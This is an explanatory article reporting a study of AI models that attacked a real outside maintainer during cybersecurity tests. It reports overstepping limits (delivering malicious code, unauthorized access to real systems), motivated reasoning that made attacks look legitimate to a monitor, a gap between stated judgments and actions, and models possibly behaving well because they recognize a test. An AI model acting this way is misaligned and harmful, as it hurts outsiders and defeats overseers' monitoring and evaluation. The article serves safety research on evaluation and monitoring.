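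Ideally, an experimenter would find the cause of a behavior by changing one feature of the saved state at a time, but Järviniemi and colleagues added their clarifications in random combinations. This mattered little for Mythos 5, because its attack rate stayed the same however many they added. If a model's attack rate fell, the average rate for each number of clarifications wouldn't show which one was responsible, so someone would have to compare the samples with a given clarification to those without it.

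They did separately test one addition to the summary with all 16 clarifications. It was a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which repeated that the maintainer was a real outsider and told the model to leave the maintainer alone and undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 then attacked in 3 of 25 samples, down from 25 of 25. The summary had already contained the facts, so most of the drop probably came from the instructions rather than from information about whom an attack would hurt.

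This result is useful because AISI had not told the agents in the original test to leave outsiders alone, and it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. But 3 out of 25 is still 12%, with an interval of 4% to 30%, which is far too high for an attack on a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators usually put such limits in the main instructions, where a model may follow them better than in a summary.

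### What the model answered and what it did

The researchers also gave the model the edited summaries and, instead of letting it continue, asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behavior when it continued from the same summaries did not change.

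Five other models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

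A question about a task is a different prompt from the task itself, so an overseer could ask Mythos 5 a hundred times whether the attack was harmful, get the right answer nearly every time, and learn little about what the model would do while working. If the overseer only checked whether the answers were consistent, a model that attacks every time it is given the task would pass.

As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers saw this in the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, where they put their questions to it after every turn. Nothing it had seen seems to justify the change. Opus 5 judged that the results of Mythos 5's commands were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of the replays, neutral in six and evidence for a link in one.

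Many of Mythos 5's arguments were poor. It often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favored the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

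This makes reasoning a less reliable guide for a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the action look legitimate. A monitor is more likely to notice such an action if it also judges the action without the model's explanation.

### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

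A replay covers only one situation, no matter how many times someone repeats it. To see whether the behavior was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 new simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed at a cybersecurity task several times. They ran each scenario two to five times per model and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
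|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

This shows that the attack by Mythos 5 was not a one-off. Every scenario starts from repeated failure, which may push a model towards forbidden methods, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack in ordinary use. It is also an average across scenarios, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5 always attacks in some scenarios or sometimes attacks in all of them.

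Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked in any run, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs hit the text limit before using all their turns.

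### When a model recognizes the test

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less in these scenarios. They were also more likely to say in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognized the test. Both explanations may be true. In the replays of the original incident, AISI's reading of the transcripts suggested that Opus 5.5 had a clean record partly because it suspected a test.

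Suppose a model recognizes a share s of its tests, and attacks at a rate v when it recognizes them and u when it doesn't. The rate that a tester sees is

r = s·v + (1 − s)·u

If the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, 300 clean runs would put its attack rate below about 1%. But if it recognizes 95% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only about 15 of the 300 runs show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and 15 clean runs are compatible with an attack rate as high as 18%.

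The tester can't measure s from the transcripts alone, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Mythos 5 raised the possibility on its own in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned an alignment test. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question.

Suspicion can also raise the rate. A model that thinks it is in a simulation might attack because it concludes that nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. This makes its 32% rate hard to interpret, so AISI left the model out of the main analysis of the replays.

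Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless recommend taking harmful conduct seriously even when the model describes its world as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 described a real maintainer as simulated, and OpenAI has found similar remarks in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion could be why it behaved well.

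Old records avoid part of this problem because they include work that nobody set up as an alignment test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) searched about 481 million transcripts for cases like four earlier incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. It found the same four and no others as serious. The first stage flagged possible internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts, so four in 481 million is not an attack rate. Searches can also miss incidents. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the set that contained the fourth incident. In the larger search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, so an argument that misled one Claude model into an attack might also mislead the one checking the record.
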